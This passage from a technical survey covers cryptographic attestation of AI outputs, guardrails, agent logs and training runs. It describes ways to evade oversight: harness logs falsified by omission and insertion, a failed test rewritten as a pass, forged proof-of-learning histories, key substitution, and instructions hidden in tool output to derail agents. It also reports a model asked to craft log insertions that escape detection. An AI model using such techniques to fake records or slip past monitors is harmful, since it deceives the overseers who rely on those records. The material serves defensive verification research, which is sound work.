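*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* describes another prototype, in which each signed receipt states whether the record had reached the disk before the reply went out. Waiting for the disk raised the median delay from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro and cut throughput from about 27,000 to about 240 requests per second. Nobody at the clinic would notice a 16-millisecond delay when the guardrail already takes several seconds. The lower throughput could matter to a large provider, because the prototype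 writes records one at a time and adding workers didn't help.

A client that keeps its receipt can later demand the matching record, so the provider can't drop it unnoticed. But the prototype doesn't authenticate timestamps, and its signer can keep two histories and show each to different people. Like Janus, the prototype makes an honest operator's records more reliable and leaves a dishonest operator fewer excuses.

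### Evidence made inside the run

A TEE can guard against false evidence. In Jin and colleagues' design, the platform signs only after the guardrail has run, so the employee can't simply type "pass" on 11 March.

The employee can, however, run the genuine program late. The measurement doesn't cover the provider's assistant, so on 11 March the employee could replace the assistant with a few lines of code that return the old answer, and then submit the nurse's old question. The guardrail would check the answer and the platform would sign. This would help the provider only if the guardrail accepted the dose. The provider would then hold a genuine attestation for the right question and answer, and the three basic checks wouldn't show that it was eight days late.

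The two time bounds fill this gap. The attestation should contain the clinic's random number, and the clinic should refuse to use the answer until the attestation arrives. A timestamp in the platform's signed document would also expose the late run, if the provider can't set the clock. The TEE therefore makes a false verdict hard to produce, while a timely receipt establishes when the provider produced it.

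### A record from a second writer

When an AI agent acts through tools, the program that runs it, called a **harness**, usually writes the only record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness falsifies that record. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider falsify the log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced.

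The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, which showed that nobody had altered the log after the harness wrote it. A hash chain can detect only alteration. Dai and colleagues also kept a separate ledger of the messages between the harness and the model, and comparing the log with this ledger exposed every omission and every invented sentence. Zhao cites this result to argue that a log's integrity is distinct from its completeness.

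The experiment is small, and the researchers knew what they had falsified. Their later tests are more convincing. In one, they set the comparison rules before any of the records existed, then applied them to runs driven by another company's model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. They also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to write additions that would escape detection. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text, but succeeded in all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record. A one-line fix stopped this in the next round.

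People reading the log did much worse. By majority vote, groups of three annotators identified 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of unaltered ones. When Dai and colleagues asked one of the models that read the logs whether each record was faithful, it flagged all 14 invented sentences, but also 5 of 13 faithful records. But when they asked only what had happened, it repeated the invented sentence as the agent's own report in every case.

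A harness can also give the model false information, which then enters the ledger of messages as well. Dai and colleagues tried this by changing the output of a failed software test to a pass before the model or the log received it. The ledger's message records contained the false result, but a separate record of the processes on the machine had captured the test's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

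All of this depends on who runs the ledger. Dai and colleagues assume that the operator is honest and that the harness can't write to the ledger or bypass it. If the clinic's provider ran both the harness and the ledger, the employee could falsify both. But a third company may hold a copy of the calls. In one set of runs, the company supplying the model had stored all 708 calls, and its copies matched the ledger exactly. If the clinic's provider rents its models, the supplier's records could show what the model answered on 3 March. If the guardrail is also a rented model, they could show whether anyone called it.

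Such second accounts don't seem to be common yet. Dai and colleagues had a language model inspect the source code of 16 agent frameworks. It found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it, and a model from another company also found none.

### Fabricated experiments and training runs

Attestations about a model are open to the same kind of fabrication, because the reader usually sees the score long after the test. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose that researchers run their experiments under an observer program. Their tool, K-Veritas, records hashes of the code and output and samples processor and memory use every second. It then sends a hash of the whole record to an outside service, which signs it. The researcher never holds the signing key, so they cannot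 make up a record afterwards and sign it without the service.

Keita and Homan define their goal with a bound on error. Let *R* be the record of the run that the observer witnessed, and let *R*\* be a record that an attacker presents with signature *σ*\*. Then

Pr[Verify(*R*\*, *σ*\*) = 1 and *R*\* ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*_sig + *ε*_hash.

The left side is the chance that verification accepts a record other than the true one. The terms on the right are the chances of a forged signature and a hash collision, both practically zero. The paper states this as a requirement for any such system, and it holds only for a "covered class" of attackers. The observer can't stop someone who modifies the operating system or firmware to feed it false readings. The outside service can't catch this either, because it receives only a hash.

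The bound also does not cover a staged experiment. A researcher could run a script that keeps the graphics processors busy and prints a score chosen in advance. The record would describe that script accurately, so *R*\* would equal *R*. Keita and Homan reply that an attacker who does this has done most of the work of real research. That work may deter a student with one graphics card, but an AI company has plenty of computing power and would avoid the work of making its model safe. The signed record does include a hash of the code, so anyone who read the script would discover the fraud.

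Training is harder to attest than an evaluation because it involves many small, sequential updates to the model's weights. In 2021, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed **proof-of-learning**. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the order of the data, and a verifier repeats some of the steps to check whether they lead from one saved state to the next. Different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier has to accept near matches.

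Attackers could exploit this tolerance. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues showed how to construct a false training history for a finished model, using altered data that made the repeated steps come close enough to pass. This fabricates a whole training run after the fact, and it could take less computation than the training itself. In 2023, Fang, Jia and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original proposal, published attacks that needed less computation and worked under more of the verifier's settings. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how training works.

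*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that builds the record during training. For every update, it stores hashes of the data and of the optimiser's state (the running values that guide each update), together with a short sketch of the weights before and after. It makes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed matrix and hashing the result. A dishonest change must either alter very many weights or show up in the sketch. The system adds each update to a signed chain and only then decides at random whether to repeat it, so the trainer must commit to the update before knowing whether it will be checked.

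Liu and Sharma repeated about 1% of the updates in their tests. As with random audits of answers, this is likely to catch a run with hundreds of false updates but will usually miss a single false update. In experiments, the system almost always detected swapped training data when enough was swapped to corrupt a model, according to earlier research. With the system, training a two-billion-parameter model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

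Liu and Sharma also prove a bound on the chance that a false history passes, but for a different version of the system from the one they measured. The proof assumes that the component that signs the chain runs inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which proves mathematically that it ran a program correctly. For speed, the version they measured instead uses a program that runs on the trainer's own computer and is scrambled to make it hard to understand. They assume that the trainer can't imitate this program, extract its code, or change it without spoiling the chain. A trainer who took it apart and recovered its keys could sign a history of training that never took place.

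## Cryptographic binding: tying the statement to the model, the check and the answer

Suppose the provider now runs its guardrail inside a TEE. A second after each check, the TEE signs "guardrail G checked this answer; verdict pass" together with the random number the clinic sent. The record is genuine and on time, but nothing in it identifies the answer, so the provider can get a harmless sentence approved and send the nurse a different one. Cryptographic binding prevents this by covering every relevant value with a single signature or proof, so that changing any of them makes verification fail.

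### What an unsigned value allows

Each row of this table assumes that the record handles the other five values correctly.

| Value left unsigned | Exchange that then succeeds | What the record needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider audits a careful model and answers the nurse with a cheaper one | A hash of the model's weights |
| Guardrail version | The provider runs last year's guardrail, which has no rule on children's doses | The TEE's measurement of the guardrail program, and a hash of the guardrail's own weights if it is a model |
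| Input | The guardrail sees a question about an adult, but the nurse asked about a child | A hash of the question |
| Output | The guardrail approves one dose and the provider sends another | A hash of the answer |
| Verdict | The guardrail returns "fail" and the provider changes the word to "pass" | The verdict itself |
| Signing key | The provider makes a key on a laptop and signs a record with all the right hashes | Evidence that the key belongs to the TEE |

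It is easy to overlook the input when deciding what to sign. Jin and colleagues let a developer sign a hash of the response alone when nobody needs to link it to the question. That might be enough for a bot that posts news summaries, but not for one that recommends drug doses, because whether a dose is safe depends on the patient.

Signing the values separately isn't enough, even if every signature includes the clinic's random number. One exchange can produce several drafts. If the guardrail rejected the first draft and passed the second, the provider could pair the second verdict with the first draft, and all the signatures would verify. The TEE therefore has to sign everything at once. With the missing values added, the clinic's record becomes

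σ = Sign(label, *n*, *h*_M, *m*, *h*_G, *h*_x, *h*_r, *v*).

Here *n* is the clinic's random number, *h*_M is the hash of the assistant's weights, *m* is the measurement of the guardrail program, *h*_G is the hash of the guardrail's weights, *h*_x and *h*_r are the hashes of the question and answer, and *v* is the verdict. The label identifies the type of message. Outsiders can test guesses against a plain hash of a short question, so a real design would use salted commitments for *h*_x and *h*_r.

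To replace any of these values, the provider would have to forge a signature or find two items with the same hash, unless two different lists of fields produce the same bytes. Cryptographic assumptions don't rule out that exception, so the programmer must ensure that different lists always produce different bytes.

### Joining the fields and labelling the message

A signature covers a string of bytes, so software must first join the fields into one string. Placing them end to end is ambiguous, since "ab" followed by "c" gives the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc".

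A provider could exploit this. Suppose the record contains the guardrail's version number followed by the number of warnings it raised, with no separator between them. Version 1 of the guardrail raises 12 warnings, and the TEE signs "112". The provider then tells a regulator that version 11 raised 2 warnings. The bytes are the same, so the signature verifies.

One remedy is to put each field's length in front of it. The true record becomes "1:1, 2:12" and the false one "2:11, 1:2", which are different strings. Another is to hash every field first and join the hashes, which all have the same length. A separator such as a comma works only if it can't occur inside a field, and questions can contain commas.

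Formats such as JSON have the opposite problem. They allow the same content to be written with different spacing or field order, so an honest record can fail verification because the clinic's software formatted it differently. The parties need a rule that gives each record exactly one encoding.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the verifier already knows. The clinic knows where the question ends and the answer begins because it sent the question, but a regulator who receives all the fields from the provider years later doesn't.

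Research papers usually leave this to the programmer. Jin and colleagues write Hash(*x*, *r*), and the comma doesn't specify how the program joins the two. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, are more explicit. Their system runs AI agents inside TEEs so that regulators can examine them before release, and it records each step in a hash chain:

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *seq*ᵢ ‖ *m*ᵢ).

Here ‖ means concatenation, *seq*ᵢ is the step's number and *m*ᵢ is a hash of the step's contents. The joined string can be split in only one way, even though step numbers vary in length, because the hashes on either side of the number have a fixed length.

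Labels address a different confusion, in which a genuine signature on one kind of message is mistaken for a signature on another. For example, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system in which several parties let a language model work on their private documents inside a TEE. The TEE signs a hash of the model's weights and also signs a hash of each document. In the simplified formulas in the paper's main text, both messages have the form Sign(Hash(file), nonce).

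If the system signed messages in that form, a dishonest party could upload the weights of a well-audited model as its "document". The TEE would sign the hash of that file, and the party could present the signature as evidence that the audited model had done the work. Duddu and He's full definitions prevent this by putting a tag at the start of each signed message, such as "InputAtt" for an input. Cryptographers call this **domain separation**. A good tag also includes the protocol's name and version, in case a later version uses the same key but puts the fields in a different order.

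The same care applies when one signature covers many records. To save time, Duddu and He arrange the results for several parties in a **Merkle tree**, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until one is left. For parties A to D, with *L* standing for the hash of each party's query and output, the TEE signs

root = Hash(Hash(*L*_A, *L*_B), Hash(*L*_C, *L*_D)).

Party C receives *L*_C, *L*_D and Hash(*L*_A, *L*_B), recomputes the root and compares it with the signed one. If software can't distinguish the hash of a record from the hash of a pair, somebody could present the pair (*L*_A, *L*_B) as a single record. The usual fix is to prefix records with one byte and pairs with another before hashing.

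### From the audit to the answer

The clinic wants to verify that the nurse's answer came from the model that passed the audit. This requires linking the audit score to the model's weights, and the weights to the answer. The protocols of Schnabl and colleagues establish both links in five steps.

1. A TEE starts from a published software image and generates a key pair for encryption. It signs the public key together with its measurement. The provider checks this before sending anything, because otherwise the host could offer a key of its own and read the weights.
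2. The provider uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the hashing.
3. The TEE signs a statement that links the hashes of the model and the audit to the result *R*. The statement goes into a transparency log.
4. For the nurse's session, a new TEE downloads that statement and includes it in its own opening attestation, along with a fresh public key. When the provider loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash is wrong.
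5. The nurse's software encrypts the question with the fresh key. The TEE runs the model, signs the model's hash, the question, the answer and *R* together, and returns everything encrypted.

The paper's text states that the attestation binds *R*, but the pseudocode for the third step signs only the two hashes and publishes *R* separately. If an engineer followed the pseudocode, someone could change the score before it reached the log, for example from a toxicity rate of 2.4% to 0.4%, and the signature would still verify. The fifth step could then repeat the false score under a genuine signature. Adding *R* to the signed values fixes this.

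Schnabl and colleagues point out that the protocol also catches honest mistakes, such as mixing up two audit results or deploying the wrong version of a model. Their description of the protocol doesn't mention a guardrail, but a provider could include one by putting the guardrail's code in the published image, so that the measurement would cover it.

The costs are high because the prototype runs the model on an ordinary processor. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE, and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares the processor without a TEE to the graphics processor. With the TEE, the overhead is about 48 times.

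An audit is affordable at the prototype's speed of 1.84 tokens per second. The prototype sent 500 prompts per test and allowed at most 256 tokens for each answer in the toxicity test. Generating the maximum amount of text would take about 19 hours and cost about $7, which the provider pays once per model. This speed is less practical for answering the nurse, because a 150-token reply would take about 80 seconds. Duddu and He used a TEE that includes an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and their similarly sized models gave short answers in two to three seconds.

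### The check and its verdict

The attestation must also link the guardrail to the answer. In the design of Jin and colleagues, the platform signs *m*, the measurement of the program *f* that wraps the guardrail, together with *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), the hash of the question and answer. The hash does not include a random number or session identifier, which matters for replay attacks.

The verdict is missing from *d* too, so the clinic has to infer it from the public code of *f*. If *f* releases an answer only after the guardrail approves it, a valid signature implies a pass. If *f* can also release flagged answers, the clinic can't tell from the signature whether the answer passed, and the program should sign the verdict explicitly.

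The measurement also doesn't cover models that *f* calls remotely. In the experiments, one guardrail was Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, which *f* called over the internet through OpenRouter. The measurement therefore fixed the code that made the call but not the classifier's weights, which were on someone else's computer. The program can check that it has reached the right service, but Jin and colleagues leave the clinic to decide whether to trust that service. To bind the guardrail's version fully, *f* would have to load the classifier inside the TEE and hash its weights.

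Another weakness is that the provider loads the private assistant after the measurement. If the assistant can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail and still obtain a signature. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text prompts, not executable code, from the provider at this stage.

Their tampering tests caught every change to the guardrail's code, the attestation and the response. But none of the simulated attacks targeted these weaker points by replacing the remote classifier or attacking *f* from inside. The tests also didn't swap the question, though such a swap should fail because *d* includes the question.

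In the TEE, the Llama Guard check took 547 milliseconds instead of 421, writing the response took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and the fact-checking guardrail took just over 20 seconds instead of 16. Signing added about 98 milliseconds to each answer, and the rest of the delay came from encryption and the network proxies that a TEE needs. The server cost 18.5 times as much because the TEE has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, but the increase was only from about $7 to $138 a month.

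Duddu and He do sign the verdict. In their system, a second language model, the monitor, reads each output and decides whether it reveals private information. The TEE makes two linked attestations:

σ_inf = Sign("InfAtt", H(*π*, σ_in, σ_M, *y*))

σ_mon = Sign("MonAtt", H(*M*_mon, σ_inf, *verdict*)).

The first attestation covers the system prompt *π* (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the earlier attestations of the inputs and the model, and the output *y*. The second covers the monitor, the verdict and the entire first attestation. Every signature also covers a nonce from the verifier. If someone changes a word of *y*, the first attestation no longer matches, and neither does anything built on it, so a monitor's "pass" for an answer of 5 mg can't be reused for an answer of 50 mg.

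When the monitor flags an output, a third model rewrites it, and the TEE attests that this model wrote the new text. The monitor's verdict still refers to the old text, so a clinic using this system would receive an answer the monitor hadn't checked. The clinic should ask for the monitor to check the rewrite too.

The binding takes very little time compared with the check. Hashing the weights took about a minute and happened only once, at startup. In the first of the three applications that Duddu and He tested, hardware attestation added between 0.07% and 0.13% to the running time. The monitor took 8.6 seconds and a rewrite took 29.4 seconds, while the answer itself took two or three. The percentages exclude the slowdown from using a TEE, which was below 7% in the benchmarks that Duddu and He cite. Their experiments measured overhead, accuracy and leakage but did not include attempts to move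 a verdict to another output, so the claim that nobody can do this rests on the construction alone.

### Policies and outcomes for agents

An agent that acts through tools needs further links. Suppose the nurse asks the assistant to look up a patient's latest kidney test and email a referral to a named specialist. The provider later reports that the agent followed its policy throughout. The report means little if the provider can choose the policy afterwards, because it could choose one that lets the agent email any record to anyone.

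KNOX prevents this by binding the policy to the prompt. A planning model reads the request before the agent has seen any outside material, and writes down the tool calls it expects, in order. The policy also includes the operating-system functions those tools need, the laws that apply and the conditions for stopping. The TEE then signs

Sign("APMAtt", H(*p*, *C*, *R*, *T*, *Γ*)),

where *p* is the prompt, *C* lists what each tool needs from the operating system, *R* is the applicable regulations, *T* is the expected sequence of calls, and *Γ* is the set of rules. If *p* were missing, the provider could present a permissive policy written for some other request.

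While the agent works, a monitor inside the TEE hashes each proposed action and compares the hash with the one expected at that position. If the agent tries to send the referral to a different address, the hashes differ and the monitor blocks the email. The TEE signs each decision together with the action and the rules it applied. At the end, one hardware signature covers the hash chain and the structure of the run, including any tasks the agent handed to other agents, so nobody can remove a branch without detection.

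Duddu and colleagues tested the prototype on simulated tools that returned placeholder text. They hid instructions in the tools' output to make the agents deviate from their plans, and the monitor blocked every deviation the agents attempted. An exact comparison of hashes should catch every such deviation, so the result mainly confirms that the program works. Making and attesting a policy took about 4.5 milliseconds, at most 0.1% of the time the planning model needed.

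KNOX has a gap between the policy it signs and the policy it enforces. A compromised tool can bypass the monitor by calling the operating system directly. In a test of 100 cases, the monitor alone stopped 74% of deviations, and kernel filters stopped the rest. But the hardware measures the system at launch, and KNOX installs these filters later, for each prompt. A verifier can therefore see which filters the policy called for but has no direct evidence that they were in place. Duddu and colleagues propose, as future work, recording the installed filters in a TEE register that accepts measurements after launch.

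A simpler approach uses a **Trusted Platform Module** (TPM), a security chip that keeps hashes of the software a computer has loaded. Each time the computer loads a component, the chip replaces the value in a register with a hash of the old value and the new component, so the final value depends on the whole sequence. The chip can sign its registers together with a small piece of outside data, and the result is called a quote. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) sets the outside data to a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a fresh random number, and uses one register to hold a digest that represents the model.

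Sokolov tried four cases:

- With the right model and a fresh number, verification succeeded.
- With a different model digest, the signature was valid but the register didn't match the expected value.
- An old quote failed against a new random number.
- A forged outcome failed when presented with a quote for the real one.

Sokolov calls this a feasibility demonstration on emulated hardware. The TPM was emulated in software, the agent's record was synthetic, and the model digest was a made-up value rather than a real model's hash.

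The fourth case, in which a false outcome is attached to an old quote, is also easier to catch than the likelier attack. A dishonest operator would probably ask the chip for a new quote over the false outcome, and a TPM signs whatever outside data the software gives it. In Jin and colleagues' design, only the measured program is supposed to fill the field for outside data, so the signature is evidence of where the data came from. A TPM design needs the same restriction, with measured software controlling who can request a quote.

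Rerunning the model wouldn't show whether it produced this outcome, since language models usually pick their words partly at random. Sokolov notes that even with the random numbers recorded, parallel hardware can round the arithmetic differently between runs. The quote shows that someone paired this outcome with this state of the machine, but not that the model would produce the outcome again.

### The right key and the right model

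All these signatures depend on the clinic having the right public key. For example, the inference receipt in Tsyrulnikov's Internet-Draft ties a model's identity to hashes of the input and output. The provider could generate a key pair on an ordinary laptop, sign a receipt containing the hashes of the audited model and the real question and answer, and give the clinic the matching public key. The signature would then verify. This attack is called **key substitution**, and it is why the draft tells verifiers to check the TEE's own attestation before relying on the receipt.

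To prevent it, the TEE generates the key pair itself, keeps the private key in protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the extra field of its hardware attestation. The clinic then confirms that the chip maker's signature covers both the key and the measurement, that the measurement matches the expected program, and that the receipt verifies under that key. If the clinic skipped the measurement check, the provider could load a program that signs false receipts into a genuine TEE, and the other checks would still pass.

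This arrangement is also faster, since the hardware has to sign only once. In KNOX, a hardware signature took three to five milliseconds, while a signature from the key inside the TEE took about 0.1 milliseconds.

In some signature schemes, an attacker who has somebody else's valid signature can construct a new key pair under which the same signature also verifies, and then claim the record as their own. Including a hash of the public key in the signed message prevents this, because the message then identifies the key that signed it.

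The model's hash identifies an exact file of weights, so saving the same weights in another format produces a different hash. It doesn't cover anything outside the file, so a provider could serve the audited weights with a system prompt that tells the model to keep its answers short and leave out warnings, and *h*_M would still be correct. Duddu and He therefore sign the system prompt alongside the model, and their model hash includes the adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The clinic's record should also have fields for the system prompt and for settings such as how randomly the model picks its words.

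If the program hashes the weights file on disk and then loads the model, the machine's operator can swap the file in between. Duddu and He avoid this problem for the parties' private inputs by hashing the copy in protected memory, and a program could do the same for the weights. When the model runs on a graphics processor, the main processor's attestation doesn't cover that device, so KNOX adds evidence from the graphics processor to each attestation of a model's output.

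A correct hash is useful to the clinic only if someone has linked it to a model the clinic has reason to trust. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the log entry with the audit score provides this link. Sokolov points out that with a TPM, someone must first set up the chip to record the model's hash, and not every deployment does this today.

### Binding without trusted hardware

A provider can also bind its answers to a model without a TEE. It first publishes a commitment *C* = Commit(*W*; *s*), where *W* is the model's weights and *s* is a salt. With each answer *r* to a question *x*, it sends a zero-knowledge proof of this statement:

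"I know *W* and *s* such that *C* = Commit(*W*; *s*) and *r* = *F*(*W*, *x*)."

*F* is a public description of how the model computes its answers, and it plays the same role as the measured code in a TEE. To answer with a cheaper model, the provider would have to open *C* to different weights or prove a false statement, and both should be infeasible. To cover a guardrail as well, the provider commits to the guardrail's weights separately and adds a clause to the statement saying that the guardrail returned "pass" for *x* and *r*.

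A proof is valid whoever made it, so the provider has no signing key to substitute here, but the clinic still has to get *C* from a reliable source. If the model picks words at random, the statement should also fix the random numbers, for example by deriving them from the clinic's nonce. Otherwise the provider could run the model repeatedly and prove whichever answer it preferred.

Leaving out a value can weaken a proof, just as it can weaken a signature. In many proof systems, the prover sends a first message, receives a random challenge and responds to it. To avoid this exchange, the prover computes the challenge itself, as a hash. The proof's security then depends on which values go into the hash.

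A small example shows the danger. Alice publishes *Y* = *g*ʷ, in a group where nobody can feasibly work out *w* from *Y*, and wants to prove that she knows *w*. She picks a random *k* and computes *A* = *g*ᵏ, *c* = Hash(*A*) and *z* = *k* + *cw*. Anyone can check that

*g*ᶻ = *A* · *Y*ᶜ.

Because the hash covers only *A*, a cheat can pick *A* and *z* at random, compute *c* = Hash(*A*) and then set *Y* = (*g*ᶻ/*A*)^(1/*c*). The equation holds even though the cheat doesn't know *w*. Computing *c* = Hash(*A*, *Y*) prevents this, because the cheat must then choose *Y* before learning *c*. In a proof about an AI model, the commitment *C* takes the place of *Y*.

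In an audit, the provider must also commit to a model before seeing the auditor's data. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider that sees the data first can build a model to fit the test questions, and the model's score is then almost no guide to how it performs on new data.

The remedy is for the provider to publish *C* first and for the auditor to draw the questions afterwards. Statistics then limits how misleading the score can be. If the model's true accuracy is *p* and the auditor draws *n* questions independently, Hoeffding's inequality gives

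Pr[score ≥ *p* + *ε*] ≤ e^(−2*nε*²).

With 500 questions, the chance that the score exceeds the true accuracy by ten percentage points or more is at most about 1 in 22,000. The bound fails if the provider saw the questions before choosing the model, because the choice then depends on them. It also weakens if the provider can submit many models and publish only the best score, so the auditor should record every attempt and draw new questions each time.

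Trusted hardware doesn't remove this problem. In Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the model reaches the TEE before the auditor's data does, but the prototype used public benchmarks that any provider could have trained on. The signature shows that the TEE tested this model on this data, but not which existed first. A provider could show that the model came first by entering its hash in a transparency log before the auditor selects the questions.

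Speed is the main argument for hardware. Attestation added less than 1% to the running time in both KNOX and Duddu and He's system, while proofs in *Sable* take dozens of times as long to generate as the answers they cover. If the assistant took two seconds to answer the nurse, the proof would take more than a minute, and she would have to wait for it or act on an unverified dose.

Slow proofs are acceptable for an audit. If each of 500 test questions took a minute and a half, as in *Sable*'s test, the proofs would take about half a day on one machine, and the provider would need them only once per model. The provider could then load the same weights into a TEE, which would check them against *C* and sign the individual answers. The audit score would no longer depend on the chip maker's honesty, but the link from the model to each answer would still depend on it.

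## Leakage of content through the attestation's own fields

The clinic's record now ties the nurse's question to the model, the guardrail, the answer and the verdict. But someone who sees the record in a public log or at an outside verification service could sometimes work out the question from it.

### Guessing the question from its hash

Suppose the record contains *h* = Hash(*x*), a plain hash of the question. An outsider can hash likely questions until one matches *h*. If the nurse asked about one of 500 common drugs, for one of 20 age groups, in one of 100 usual phrasings, there are a million possibilities. A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. A longer hash wouldn't help, because the number of likely questions would stay the same.

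Guan acknowledges that AEX attestations can leak content through their hashes of the request and the output. Without a nonce, the same text always gives the same hash, so an observer may find a predictable request or output by working through a dictionary of guesses.

Long answers are usually harder to guess than questions, but AEX's checkpoints for streamed answers could make guessing easier. Each checkpoint contains a running hash of everything sent so far. With two consecutive hashes, an attacker can test guesses at the text between them without knowing what came before. A piece of three words has far fewer possibilities than an answer of 150, so frequent checkpoints could expose a predictable answer piece by piece. Many chat services put a random identifier in each piece, which would make guessing harder, although the identifiers aren't intended for that purpose.

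Publishing only a signature over the question, without the hash, doesn't hide the question either, because anyone with the public key can test a guess by checking whether the signature verifies for it. A deliberately slow hash function, like the ones websites use for passwords, delays guessing. But at a tenth of a second per guess, one machine can still try a million guesses in about 28 hours, which may not deter someone who wants to know about a particular patient.

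Duddu and He write that hashes of private values, such as the documents parties submit to their system, "reveal nothing about their plaintext". But their input attestation uses an unsalted SHA-256 hash of each party's input. In one of their examples, each party submits a short list of prescribed drugs, such as warfarin and aspirin. With 2,000 drugs to choose from, there are about two million possible pairs, and an attacker who knows how the party formats its list could try them all in a fifth of a second.

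In practice, a hash hides the content of a long clinical note with unpredictable wording, but not that of short lists, forms, or standard letters in which only one detail varies. The worst case is a yes-or-no verdict. Duddu and He hash the monitor's verdict together with the monitor's identity and an earlier attestation, so a reader who has the identity and the attestation can find the verdict in at most two guesses.

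The same paper does mention salts in one place, for signatures that cover a batch. A party may then receive a hash of another party's query and answer, and Duddu and He say that salting keeps this hash from revealing anything. The input hashes need salts too.

### Who should receive the salt

A **salted commitment** to a message *m* is

*C* = Hash(*s*, *m*),

where *s* is a secret random value, typically 32 bytes long. An attacker who guesses the right question still can't confirm it without *s*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. To open the commitment, someone reveals *s* and *m*, and the reader recomputes *C*. The provider can't open it to a different message later, because that would require two inputs with the same hash.

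The salt should go only to those meant to check the content. The clinic nurse's software shares the salt with the TEE over an encrypted connection and checks that *C* matches the question. A log operator or an outside verification service receives only *C*, which is enough to check the signature. If the clinic later complains to a regulator, it can hand over *s* and *m*.

Every record needs a new salt. If the clinic reused a salt, two identical questions would give identical commitments, and anyone who received the salt for one record could start guessing the contents of the others. The question and the answer also need separate salts. Otherwise, the clinic couldn't show someone the answer without exposing the question to guessing.

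The main drawback is that the clinic has to store the salts. If it loses one, it can no longer prove what the record was about. It could save space by deriving all its salts from one master key and the record numbers, but anyone who stole that key could test guesses against every record. Salts do make deletion easier, because if everyone who holds *s* and *m* deletes them, the commitment can stay in an append-only log without letting anyone test guesses.

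The clinic's nonce can't replace the salt, even though both are random. A nonce shows that a record is fresh, so whoever checks freshness must see it. If the record prints the nonce *n* next to Hash(*n*, *m*), the attacker includes *n* in every guess, and the search still takes a tenth of a second. The nonce does prevent the attacker from preparing a table of hashes in advance, and it gives identical questions different hashes.

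AEX gets those smaller benefits for requests, because the request hash includes a nonce if the client supplies one. But the issuer echoes the nonce back, so anyone who obtains the whole response can use the nonce too. The output hash for answers that arrive in one piece doesn't include the nonce. Duddu and He's TEE signs the nonce beside the input hash instead of mixing it in, so the same document has the same hash in every session. A record that needs both freshness and secrecy should have a visible nonce and a private salt.

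### Reasons and scores

Choosing among a million equally likely questions involves about 20 bits of uncertainty, since halving the list 20 times leaves roughly one question. Salted commitments don't reduce this uncertainty, but the record's readable fields can.

Free-text reasons are the most obvious problem. A record containing "blocked: methotrexate dose for a pregnant patient" discloses the content directly. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model in a TEE reads someone's private data and issues a signed claim about it. The sample credential in the paper certifies that a person has stable income from employment, but it also includes a sentence of evidence, which reveals that a single payer has made deposits every two weeks for over 14 months. A landlord who only needed to know that the income was stable would also learn these details.

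A fixed list of reason codes limits this leakage. A code from a list of 16 reveals at most four bits, whereas a 20-word sentence could reveal a couple of hundred. However, unusual failures end up under "other", and those are often the cases that the guardrail's maintainers most need to understand.

A precise risk score can help an attacker narrow down the question even when its hash is salted. Suppose the guardrail is public and the record gives its score as 0.7318. The attacker runs the guardrail on all million candidate questions and keeps the ones with that score. If the scores are spread evenly over 10,000 values, about 100 questions remain. Running the guardrail takes much longer than hashing, but the attacker can reuse the results for every later record.

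Rounding the score to one of ten values would narrow a list of one million possible questions to about 100,000. A bare "pass" reveals even less, ruling out only 1% of the list if 99% of questions pass, though a "fail" would cut the list to 10,000. But with rounded scores, a regulator can't see how many answers only just passed.

In a TEE, the measured program can compare the score with a threshold and sign only the result. This doesn't help if a regulator later asks about a stricter threshold. For that, the record can include a commitment *C* = Commit(*q*; *s*) to the score *q*, and the provider can later prove this statement in zero knowledge:

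"I know *q* and *s* such that *C* = Commit(*q*; *s*) and *q* < *τ*."

If scores are whole numbers, *q* < *τ* means that *τ* − 1 − *q* isn't negative. One way to prove this is to commit to the binary digits of that difference, then prove that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they represent the difference. The proof covers only the arithmetic, so the TEE must still attest that the guardrail returned *q*.

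A reader who can choose the threshold repeatedly can also recover the score by halving the range each time, which finds one value among 10,000 in at most 14 answers. The parties should therefore agree on a few thresholds in advance. Zero-knowledge credentials work well for simple claims, such as proving that someone is over 18 without showing a birth date, but Breckenridge and colleagues object that each type of claim needs its own custom circuit, which people without technical training can't read.

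### Lengths and times

The length of a response can hint at its content, since refusals are usually short and a long answer may suggest a complicated patient. A record reveals that length directly if it includes the token count, and indirectly if its own size depends on the content. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) gives the example of a medical log in which a large record may indicate an imaging scan or a long clinical note.

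Kao addresses this leakage by giving every record the same number of fields, usually 8 to 12, and putting a fixed-length hash in each. In tests on synthetic data, a prototype produced about 35,000 records a second on a single thread, so the overhead is small. However, the hashes are unsalted, and splitting an event into separate fields makes its contents easier to guess.

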